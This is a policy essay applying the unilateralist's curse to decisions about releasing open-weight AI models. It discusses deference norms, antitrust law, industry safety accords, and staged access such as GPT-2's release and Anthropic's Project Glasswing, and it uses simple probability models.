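A developer can instead correct its own estimate to allow for the curse. The threshold rule does this without any communication. A developer that knows what others think can also treat their disagreement as evidence that its own estimate may be wrong. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same assumptions, and each knows the other's final estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal.

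Real developers start from different assumptions. One may worry most about AI being concentrated in a few companies, and another about biological weapons, so they could read the same test report and still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can do the necessary calculations, because the values at stake are seldom expressed as numbers that can be compared.

The remaining route avoids this difficulty because nobody has to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues call it moral deference and sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought." A developer that thinks its model is safe still withholds it if the group decides against release, but continues to argue that the group is wrong. The other developers can still consider its arguments and may later come to agree.

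### What a developer about to publish would have to do

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three norms for deciding when to defer. One is to defer to existing laws and customs that would lift the curse. This norm is easy to accept because people already respect many of these laws and customs, but it can mean deferring to a biased institution.

In 2026, a developer about to publish a model's weights often had no outside decision to defer to. The government testers who assessed Kimi K3 made no recommendation about publication, so Moonshot could have accepted all their findings and still published. Chinese policy favoured open releases at the time, so it would not have stopped Moonshot either.

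Under the second norm, the developer calls for a majority vote among those able to make the release. If the vote takes place, it accepts the result and encourages the others to do the same. Moonshot would have had to ask the other companies with comparable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and wait for their answer. The norm doesn't settle what a developer should do if the others refuse to vote.

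The third norm covers that case. The developer imagines the vote and publishes only if it expects a majority to approve. This requires no meeting or agreement, but it works only if the developer has some evidence of what the others think.

In the model, suppose that good and bad releases are equally common and that a developer estimates a release's value at +1. Because the estimate contains error, the developer's best guess of the true value is +0.5. It should therefore put the probability that each other developer favours the release at about 66 per cent. Any positive estimate would lead it to predict a majority in favour. If developers deferred to a majority they had predicted from their own tests alone, they would therefore publish in the same cases as before, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 57.8 per cent.

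Bostrom and colleagues accept that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. They still expect the norm to help somewhat, provided the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic.

Z.ai had some evidence of this kind before it published the GLM-5.3 weights in August. OpenAI's president had publicly warned against open-weight models with such strong cyber skills, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had published weights of their own. Z.ai could have predicted either result, depending on which companies it imagined voting.

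### Who should have a vote?

The simplest answer is for everyone who could release a model to vote on whether to release it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the members of such a group are often easy to identify. The few companies that hold frontier models certainly are, but they also compete with one another.

Suppose that three of five voters sell closed models and would each lose 1 from a rival's open-weight release, while the other two would each gain 1. If they all weigh their own gain or loss alongside their estimate of the public good, they reject a release with V* = +1 about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for disinterested voters. They also approve a release with V* = −1 less often, 1.7 per cent of the time compared with 3.1 per cent, but only because most of them sell closed models. If most voters gained from open releases, the group would reject fewer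 beneficial releases and approve more harmful ones than disinterested voters would.

Another option is to admit everyone who is competent to judge the release, whether or not they could carry it out themselves. Academic researchers, government testers and people who defend computer networks would bring knowledge that developers lack, and most would have less money at stake. However, somebody would have to choose these experts, and that choice could decide the result.

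The moral case for a wider vote rests on who bears the consequences. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two of the three actors who could take a step think it would be for the best. Nearly all of the millions of other people it would affect think it would do more harm than good. It seems wrong for those two actors' votes to outweigh the views of millions.

Publishing a powerful model's weights affects people in every country, but nobody can hold a worldwide vote before each release, and most voters would know little about the model. A workable compromise would have independent experts estimate the size of the dangers and benefits, which they can do better than voters. But experts have no special claim to decide how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit, so governments or other representatives could settle that in advance in published criteria.

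There is also an argument for excluding developers who could make the release but won't commit to the result of a vote. Those who do commit give up some of their freedom to decide, so it seems unfair to let a developer that intends to publish whatever the result influence what they may do. Excluding that developer may also give it a reason to commit, since it would then have a say over its rivals' releases.

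### Two precedents from biology

Bostrom and colleagues cite two cases of collective restraint by scientists as relevant. In one, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the safety concerns together. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where the participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

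In the other precedent, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. The agreement had no legal force. In 2001 a team had described how it altered mousepox so that the virus overcame resistance in mice, and in 2002 another team had reported making poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Some people thought such work could help somebody develop biological weapons.

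The 1974 pause probably held partly because it lasted only about seven or eight months and everyone knew that a joint discussion would follow. Scientists who disagreed had to delay their research but not abandon it, and they could still hope to persuade the others. Biologists also publish their results, so anyone who broke the pause would have found it hard to hide for long and would have lost colleagues' respect. Public funding strengthened the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976, because the agency paid for much of this research and its grant holders had to follow them.

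The journals had a different advantage, because researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal had to go through the screening even if they disagreed with it. A scientist rejected by one journal could try another, so an agreement between many journals was more effective than a strict policy at one.

AI developers lack some of these advantages. A company can earn money from a model it releases during a pause, and it does not need a journal's approval. The nearest equivalents to journals are platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which distribute most open-weight models. These platforms could agree to screen the most capable models before hosting them. A developer they refused could still host the files itself, but it would reach fewer users and would have to explain the refusal.

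In the summer of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests. A pause as long as the one before Asilomar would therefore have given a developer outside the agreement enough time to catch up, unless it paused too.

### What AI developers had agreed by December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, which Trump posted on his social network. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

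- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them

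None of these layers gives one company a say over another's releases. The outside auditor judges whether a company's controls work, not whether publishing the model's weights would make the world better off. A company could pass every audit and then publish the weights of a dangerous model on its own judgement. The accord's controls do cover deployment, so they may prevent some mistakes inside each company. In the model of the curse, they could reduce each developer's error, but the developer with the highest estimate of a release's value would still decide whether it happens.

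The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This comes closer to deliberation, and the group includes companies on both sides of the dispute over open weights. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort and called the accord morally binding. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other."

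It is unclear what this policing would consist of. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. The companies were already taking several of the steps or had already promised to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

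*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

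Such a body could act as the shared evaluator in the earlier example, and its effect on the curse would depend on what happened after a bad result. If it only published scores, each developer would still decide for itself, with better information. If its members agreed not to release a model that failed, they would be deferring to it in what they did. They would then have to decide whether the same tests suit hosted models and open weights, because a fault that a company can fix on its own servers may be permanent once the weights are published.

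In early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, signed another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations began two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. The ten principles concern responsible and human-centred development. Such general aims give developers a common vocabulary, but two developers could accept all ten and still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

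One event in September showed what deference would add. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A rival with a similar model could have treated this as evidence that its own release was riskier than it thought, but it would have needed to know what OpenAI had found to judge how strong that evidence was. The accord's four layers did not require OpenAI to share its findings with the rival, or the rival to wait for them.

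### May rivals lawfully agree to hold back?

Consultation between competitors also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

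American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may decide by itself to keep a product off the market. A developer that raises its own threshold, or imagines how others would vote, therefore runs little legal risk. Sharing safety test results is somewhat riskier, especially if the companies also reveal prices or launch dates. A binding vote on whether a competitor may launch a product is the riskiest, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

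Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust law if they vote on releases. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the argument that competition was itself dangerous. AI companies that agreed to withhold models because a race would be unsafe might have to make a similar argument. A common testing standard that left each company free to compete would be easier to defend.

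A waiver would remove some of this uncertainty, but it could also protect collusion. Closed developers could agree to delay cheap rival products and call the delay a safety measure. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, although they welcomed guidance from regulators. President Trump's support for the accord was not a waiver, because the accord changed no law.

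Developers could reduce the risk by consulting through a public body. Each would send its test results to a government evaluator such as CAISI, which would publish an overall assessment, and each would then decide alone whether to release. The companies would learn much of what they could learn in a private meeting, without making any agreement with one another. They would also have the evidence they need to imagine how a vote among them would go, though there would be no binding vote.

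### Secrets, profits and outsiders

Consultation is hardest when the information itself is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make an enormous explosion possible. He rightly assumed that other scientists could make the same discovery. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on an atomic bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

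Rotblat could not ask other physicists whether to reveal the idea without revealing it. A developer that finds a dangerous method, such as a cheap way to give any model advanced hacking skills, faces the same problem. Even asking trusted rivals to vote on releasing the method would give it to them, so the developer may have to rely on the threshold rule or on a very small group of advisers. Developers can consult more easily about releasing weights, because evaluators can test a hosted model and report what it can do without receiving the files.

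Profit also limits deference. The principle of conformity is meant for those who act out of concern for the common good, so a company that publishes mainly to gain customers has no reason to follow it, however well it understands the curse. In September, when the leaders of several AI companies said development needed to slow down, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed profit among the obstacles to slowing down together. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations, although OpenAI said it would hold off that year while it continued its safety work.

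Deference is also the greatest sacrifice for the developer with the most to gain from acting. A company that sells hosted access loses little by promising never to publish its weights, but a smaller one that lacks computing capacity may depend on open releases to reach users. Moonshot was in that position in July. If both kinds of company make the same promise, the smaller one gives up far more and may expect something in return, such as access to computing capacity.

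The accord's six signatories did not include Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. Suppose that seven developers hold a capability whose release has V* = −1. If each decides alone, the chance of a mistaken release is about 70 per cent. If five of them pool their estimates and decide together while two stay outside, the chance drops to about 30 per cent, nearly all of it from the two outsiders.

The five could still influence the outsiders by publishing what they know. If each outsider gave the group's pooled estimate full weight alongside its own, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 3 per cent, even though neither had promised anything. This assumes that the outsiders trust the group, want what is good for everyone and make errors independent of the group's. A Chinese company may suspect that American rivals are issuing a warning to protect their own sales. Assessments by a body on which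 both countries are represented would be easier to believe.

The two governments had made a small start on this in the week before the accord, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Rugaber and colleagues report. But the channel deals with harm that has already begun, so it doesn't provide the consultation needed before open weights are published. President Trump showed little interest in going further and asked why he would want to do anything while the United States was leading.

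### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives reasons to doubt that conformity should be encouraged wherever the conditions for the curse hold. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents and visionaries whom most of their contemporaries opposed and existing institutions tried to suppress. If those people had followed the principle of conformity, the world might be worse off.

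Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military situation in Vietnam was. Many others were cleared to read them, and most presumably did not think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those able to leak them, he would probably have concluded that he should keep quiet.

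Hornbein takes this objection much further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. His examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, and he notes that the 2013 version of the paper acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church. He argues that society already holds back people who would act alone. They want to fit in and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk prison, lawsuits or the loss of jobs and funding. Above all, it is hard to find a better way of doing anything. A general rule of conformity would add to these obstacles.

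His objection is consistent with the mathematics. If people are much too reluctant to act, giving several of them the chance may bring the amount of action closer to what it should be. Removing the curse would then leave the reluctance uncorrected. Armstrong makes a related point about business. Market societies depend on innovators who pursue projects that most people think worthless, and most of these projects fail. The curse is therefore a poor reason to discourage enterprise in general, though it may be a good warning to an individual entrepreneur.

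Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may be misleading, because people remember the rare lone actors who achieved something extraordinary and forget the more numerous ones who did moderate harm. They add that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg, since many people outside the government would have wanted him to release the documents. They also argue that even if lone action has done more good than harm overall, it may still happen too often in some areas.

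The last reply is the strongest, but it narrows the principle. Bostrom and colleagues recommend conformity where the curse's bias towards action outweighs other pressures against acting. They suggest that science may have moved closer to this condition. Before the Enlightenment, scholars had strong reasons to defer to the Church, whereas scientists now win prizes for being original and for being first. Anyone who appeals to the curse in a particular field therefore has to show that the pressures against acting there are weak.

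Hornbein thinks the principle is a poor fit for the fields that need special caution. He argues that in weapons technology, people widely understand the dangers, and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb article is a counterexample, because its publishers acted for public-spirited reasons. His recommendation to rely on arguments about specific harms rather than a general suspicion of acting alone is stronger. When others object to a release, a developer should ask what they know about the danger that it does not, rather than give up the release merely because they dislike it.

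Some readers of his essay defended a middle position. One worried that people who fear the curse would discourage independent thinking, even though a group's judgement is only worth following if its members have reached it separately. He advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' idea of deferring only in action. Another reader thought that acting alone had been good in the past but would stop being so once a single invention could end everything. A third replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own time.

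### Is publishing weights like blowing the whistle?

Supporters of open weights may see themselves in Ellsberg's position. A few powerful organisations hold something the public cannot examine, and one actor decides to release it. In both cases the release is irreversible, and most of those who could do it have chosen not to.

However, many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct that the documents revealed, as a reader of Hornbein's essay pointed out. That made them poor judges of the common good, so their silence was weak evidence that a leak would do harm. A developer's refusal to publish weights can also reflect self-interest, since closed models earn money. But independent testers and security researchers with nothing to sell may share that developer's worries about a particular model, and a developer considering release has less excuse for ignoring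 them.

Ellsberg also risked prison, whereas a company that publishes weights can gain users, investors and prestige. Suppose, in the model, that five people could each leak a document, that the leak would have a value of +1 for everyone, and that each person treats the risk of punishment as a loss of 2. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is only 57.8 per cent. If the leak would instead have a value of −1, the chance is 0.7 per cent. The risk of punishment already prevents nearly all the harmful leaks and many of the good ones, so adding a duty to conform would mostly prevent good leaks.

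Now suppose that five companies could each publish a model with V* = −1 and gain 0.5 for themselves by doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is 84.2 per cent. Hornbein's argument that society already discourages lone action applies well to the people in the first case, but not to companies that expect a reward.

Publishing model weights also has different effects from leaking a document. Citizens learned from the Pentagon Papers what their government had done, so they could judge it and vote accordingly. Published weights let every recipient use the model's abilities, whether or not anyone else approves. Publication can also serve the public's need to know, because outsiders can examine the model for faults, but it always supplies the capability as well.

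People inside AI companies can often warn of a danger without releasing a dangerous model. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a stark warning about AI's danger to humanity. Huamani and Chan report that the heads of several rival companies called for slower development in the days that followed. The researcher acted alone but gave no one a dangerous model. Likewise, an employee who discovers that a company has hidden alarming test results can give them to a regulator or a journalist without leaking the weights. Journalists would still have to leave out details that could help an attacker, and several newspapers with the same documents would face a small unilateralist situation, because any one of them could publish those details.

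## Can staged access replace a single yes-or-no decision?

A developer can open a model to a few people first, or open only some of its abilities, just as a journalist can leave dangerous details out of a story. Under staged access, the developer decides separately before each step, using what it learned from the previous one. An overoptimistic developer may then discover its mistake while it can still correct it.

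This works best while the model is hosted, because the developer can then reverse a step that turns out badly.

### A hosted trial in numbers

Suppose a new model is either benign or harmful, and publishing its weights would be worth +10 if it is benign and −40 if it is harmful (all numbers here are invented). The available evidence puts the chance that it is harmful at 30 per cent, so publishing today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average. But the developer optimistically puts that chance at 10 per cent, and so calculates that publishing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5.

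The developer could instead run a hosted trial for six months and publish only if no serious harm appears. If the model is benign, the trial brings 1 unit of benefit, the delay reduces the value of publishing from 10 to 9, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm stops publication. If the model is harmful, the trial does 2 units of harm and has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the danger.

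| | If benign | If harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights today | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Hosted trial, then publish if no harm appears | +9.1 | −10 | +3.4 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial lowers the chance that harmful weights become public from 30 to 6 per cent. The developer can accept it without admitting to being too optimistic, because even at the developer's own estimate of a 10 per cent chance of harm, the trial is worth 7.2, compared with 5 for publishing today. Staging is therefore easier to accept than deference, which requires a developer to give up a release it believes in. But a developer that put the chance of harm below about 3 per cent would still prefer to publish immediately, and a large group may well include a developer that confident.

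The benefit also depends on what share of harmful models the trial exposes. If it exposed only half, its average value would be −0.2, slightly worse than never releasing.

In the model of the curse, there is a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one of five developers acting alone will publish an AI model with V* = −1. If each developer with a favourable first estimate runs a trial that gives a second, independent estimate, and publishes only if the average of the two is above zero, the chance of a mistaken release falls to 23 per cent. It falls to 3.5 per cent if the trial's error is half as large as the first estimate's and the developers give the trial four times the weight. A trial that repeated the original tests, with the same faults, would leave the chance at 57.8 per cent.

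### GPT-2

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text convincingly for several paragraphs. It announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse on a large scale. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

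Everyone could download the smaller versions, while selected research partners studied the larger ones before the public got them. The partners found that many readers considered the text credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's software detected the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

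By then a copy was already public. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built his own version of the full model and announced in June that he would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same. Leahy's decision not to publish had delayed the release of a copy by less than two months.

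OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was also less reversible than a hosted trial. Each step published the weights of a larger model, so the company could withhold the next size but could not recall the ones already released. Releasing small versions first gives useful warning only if the dangers grow gradually with size. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through hosted access and did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

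### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that a group including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to open Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to offer similar models widely once it had better safeguards, which it would first try on a less dangerous model.

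The trial soon showed that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, was now the main difficulty. On 22 May, Anthropic reported results from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated as serious. Of these, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 530 serious flaws, but they had fixed only 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

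A head start has to give defenders enough time to fix the flaws in their code as well as find them. A company that allowed only the month it expected defenders to need for searching might have opened the model before anybody had fixed most of what they found.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, finds it odd that so few had been fixed, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence against Schneier's first point. Anthropic also had a reason to withhold some details, since describing a flaw before users have installed the fix helps attackers.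 But Schneier's complaint about trust applies to any staged release in which the developer collects the evidence and decides how much of it to publish.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of the organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

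In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it called robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to a public version.

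Anthropic gave evidence for the change. External testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. In another test, Fable 5 refused every harmful request about cyberattacks, even when the testers used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak after brief testing. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders could not tell which result had led Anthropic to make the change.

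The next correction came quickly because Fable 5 was hosted, which let Anthropic withdraw it after the government's order of 12 June and bring it back with a stronger filter.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic began offering a model in two forms with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is open to all paying users, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biology can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic kept both forms for version 5.1, described in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, and for version 5.2, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) of 9 November.

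Access depends on the request as well as the person. If a member of the public asks Fable 5.2 for something that its filters flag as a possible cyberattack, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Flagged questions about biology go to Claude Opus 5. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gets Fable 5.2 without applying for access.

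Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
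| What they must show | Identity, the work they do, basic security controls | Also a record of security testing, background checks and stricter controls | Also authority to test such systems, and why the level below is not enough |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |

Some of the changes before November responded to problems that earlier steps had revealed. In June Anthropic's filters diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and the company later adjusted the biology filter to reduce false alarms. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company created a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws. The fund addressed the shortage of fixes that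 Project Glasswing had uncovered.

Anthropic uses the conditions for the three levels to assess applicants, but approval also covers new models as they come out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3 per cent on one test of hacking ability, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An organisation that Anthropic approved for the older model can therefore receive a considerably stronger one without Anthropic reconsidering whether to trust that organisation. A stricter scheme would check existing users again whenever a new model crossed a set level of capability.

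### Who counts as trustworthy?

In June, Anthropic chose partners by how many people an attack on their software could affect. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited access. It favours large suppliers, but smaller organisations also benefit when those suppliers fix their products. A hospital with its own unusual software doesn't get this benefit, and neither does a small security firm that competes with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, both of which had access from the start. Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic, were also in the launch group.

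The October scheme is more open, since anyone can read the conditions and apply, but established organisations can meet them more easily. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get only the lowest level of access. These rules make it harder for an attacker to pose as a security firm, but they also exclude some capable defenders.

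Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it rejects can try again after seven days, but Anthropic will judge the new application too. It would be fairer to let rejected applicants ask somebody outside the company to review the decision. The reviewer could also look for patterns, such as whether the company rejects its competitors or applicants from certain countries more often.

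Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone equal access, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least $200,000 of chips, not counting servers. A hosted model with fair access rules could therefore reach more defenders than open weights would.

### Staged routes to open weights

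Developers can also use stages to decide whether to publish weights at all. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model should become more open only as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. Most models could still have open weights. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could run experiments without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help set the thresholds.

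Restricted downloads have been compared with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers study sensitive health data. But anyone who leaks a model's weights makes its abilities available to the world. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download.

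Restricted downloads create a new unilateralist situation, because every recipient can publish the weights. If each laboratory with a copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent with 20 laboratories and 87 per cent with 200. A sandbox avoids this problem, so it is the better choice when researchers don't need to handle the weights directly.

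A developer can also review a model's risks before publishing it. OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks to learn what an attacker might do with it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it.

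This kind of test provides evidence that a hosted trial can't. Users of a hosted model face its safeguards and know that the operator may be watching, so the most capable attackers have good reason to stay away or hide their activity. A trial without incidents is therefore only weak evidence that publishing the model would be safe.

Zhang suggests making such reviews more exact by specifying the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A review might show that a novice with a month and little money gains almost nothing from a model, without showing how much a well-funded team with two years would gain. If the developer had specified both attackers beforehand, it could not present the result for the novice as if it also covered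 the team.

Comparing a new model with those already available also has a drawback, because the standard moves with every release. If each developer may publish a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases raise the level of danger by 63 per cent, although each step looks small. A fixed threshold would prevent this.

### A fixed head start for defenders

A developer could also give defenders hosted access for a set period and then publish the weights. This sequence does well in Commey's model when casual misuse is fairly common. The software industry already handles flaws this way. By convention, someone who finds a flaw in a piece of software tells its maintainers and waits 90 days before describing it publicly, or about 45 days after a fix is available if that comes sooner. Everyone knows the deadline, so the maintainers have a reason to hurry and cannot keep the flaw secret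 forever.

A similar deadline for model weights would stop a developer from extending a "temporary" restriction for commercial reasons. But the weights would be released even if defenders weren't ready. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, roughly as long as maintainers took to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A fix that took that long would leave users little time to install it before the release.

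The head start could instead end when defenders have fixed a set share of the serious flaws they found and most users have installed the fixes. That condition fits the purpose better, but slow maintainers could delay publication indefinitely. A developer could set a date in advance and allow one extension if too few fixes were in place.

### When one developer skips the stages

All these schemes bind only the developers that adopt them. Suppose four of the five developers in the earlier example run the more accurate trial, while the fifth publishes based on its first estimate. The chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 rises from 3.5 to about 18 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the fifth developer. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's long review of gpt-oss, and presented no comparable tests. The two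 companies may have judged correctly that their models were safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgement.

The head start also ends when another developer publishes a similar model, whatever end date the first developer has set. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which had some of Mythos's abilities. A developer therefore can't count on having time for a long series of stages.

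Even so, the stages are useful when a rival is close behind. Defenders learn what threats to expect, and a rival that reads the results may judge its own model more cautiously.

### Who should take the last step?

Staged access can entirely replace the single yes-or-no decision for a model that stays hosted, because the developer can keep adjusting who may use it and for what. If the last step is releasing the weights openly, that step is still a yes-or-no decision that nobody can reverse, and the earlier steps only provide better evidence for it.

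The developer knows the model best, but it also wanted to publish. The next table shows how much this matters at V* = −1. Each of five developers starts a trial if it favours the release, and the trial's error is half that of a first estimate. In the last row, an outside body decides from the trial results alone. The right-hand column assumes that each developer would gain 1 for itself by publishing.

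| Who decides on publication | No private gain | Private gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, without a trial | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| Each developer, after a trial | 3.5% | 86% |
| An outside body, after a trial | 1.8% | 5.6% |

The trial removes most of the risk if the developers want only what is good for everyone, and it then matters little who makes the final decision to release. But it hardly helps when developers profit from publishing, because they go ahead despite fairly bad results. In that case, most of the reduction in risk comes from having the outside body decide.

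The body can do this only if it sees the trial's real results. If the developers' reports made every release look 0.5 better than the trial had shown, the figure of 5.6 per cent would rise to about 34 per cent. The body would therefore need direct access to the trial's records, including jailbreaks, suspected misuse and the reasons for blocking users. It would also need to test the model without its safeguards, since attackers would have that version after publication.

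Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could draw on the knowledge of many developers, but if those developers funded it or chose its members, it might share their interest in publishing. A government office would answer to voters, but only those in one country.

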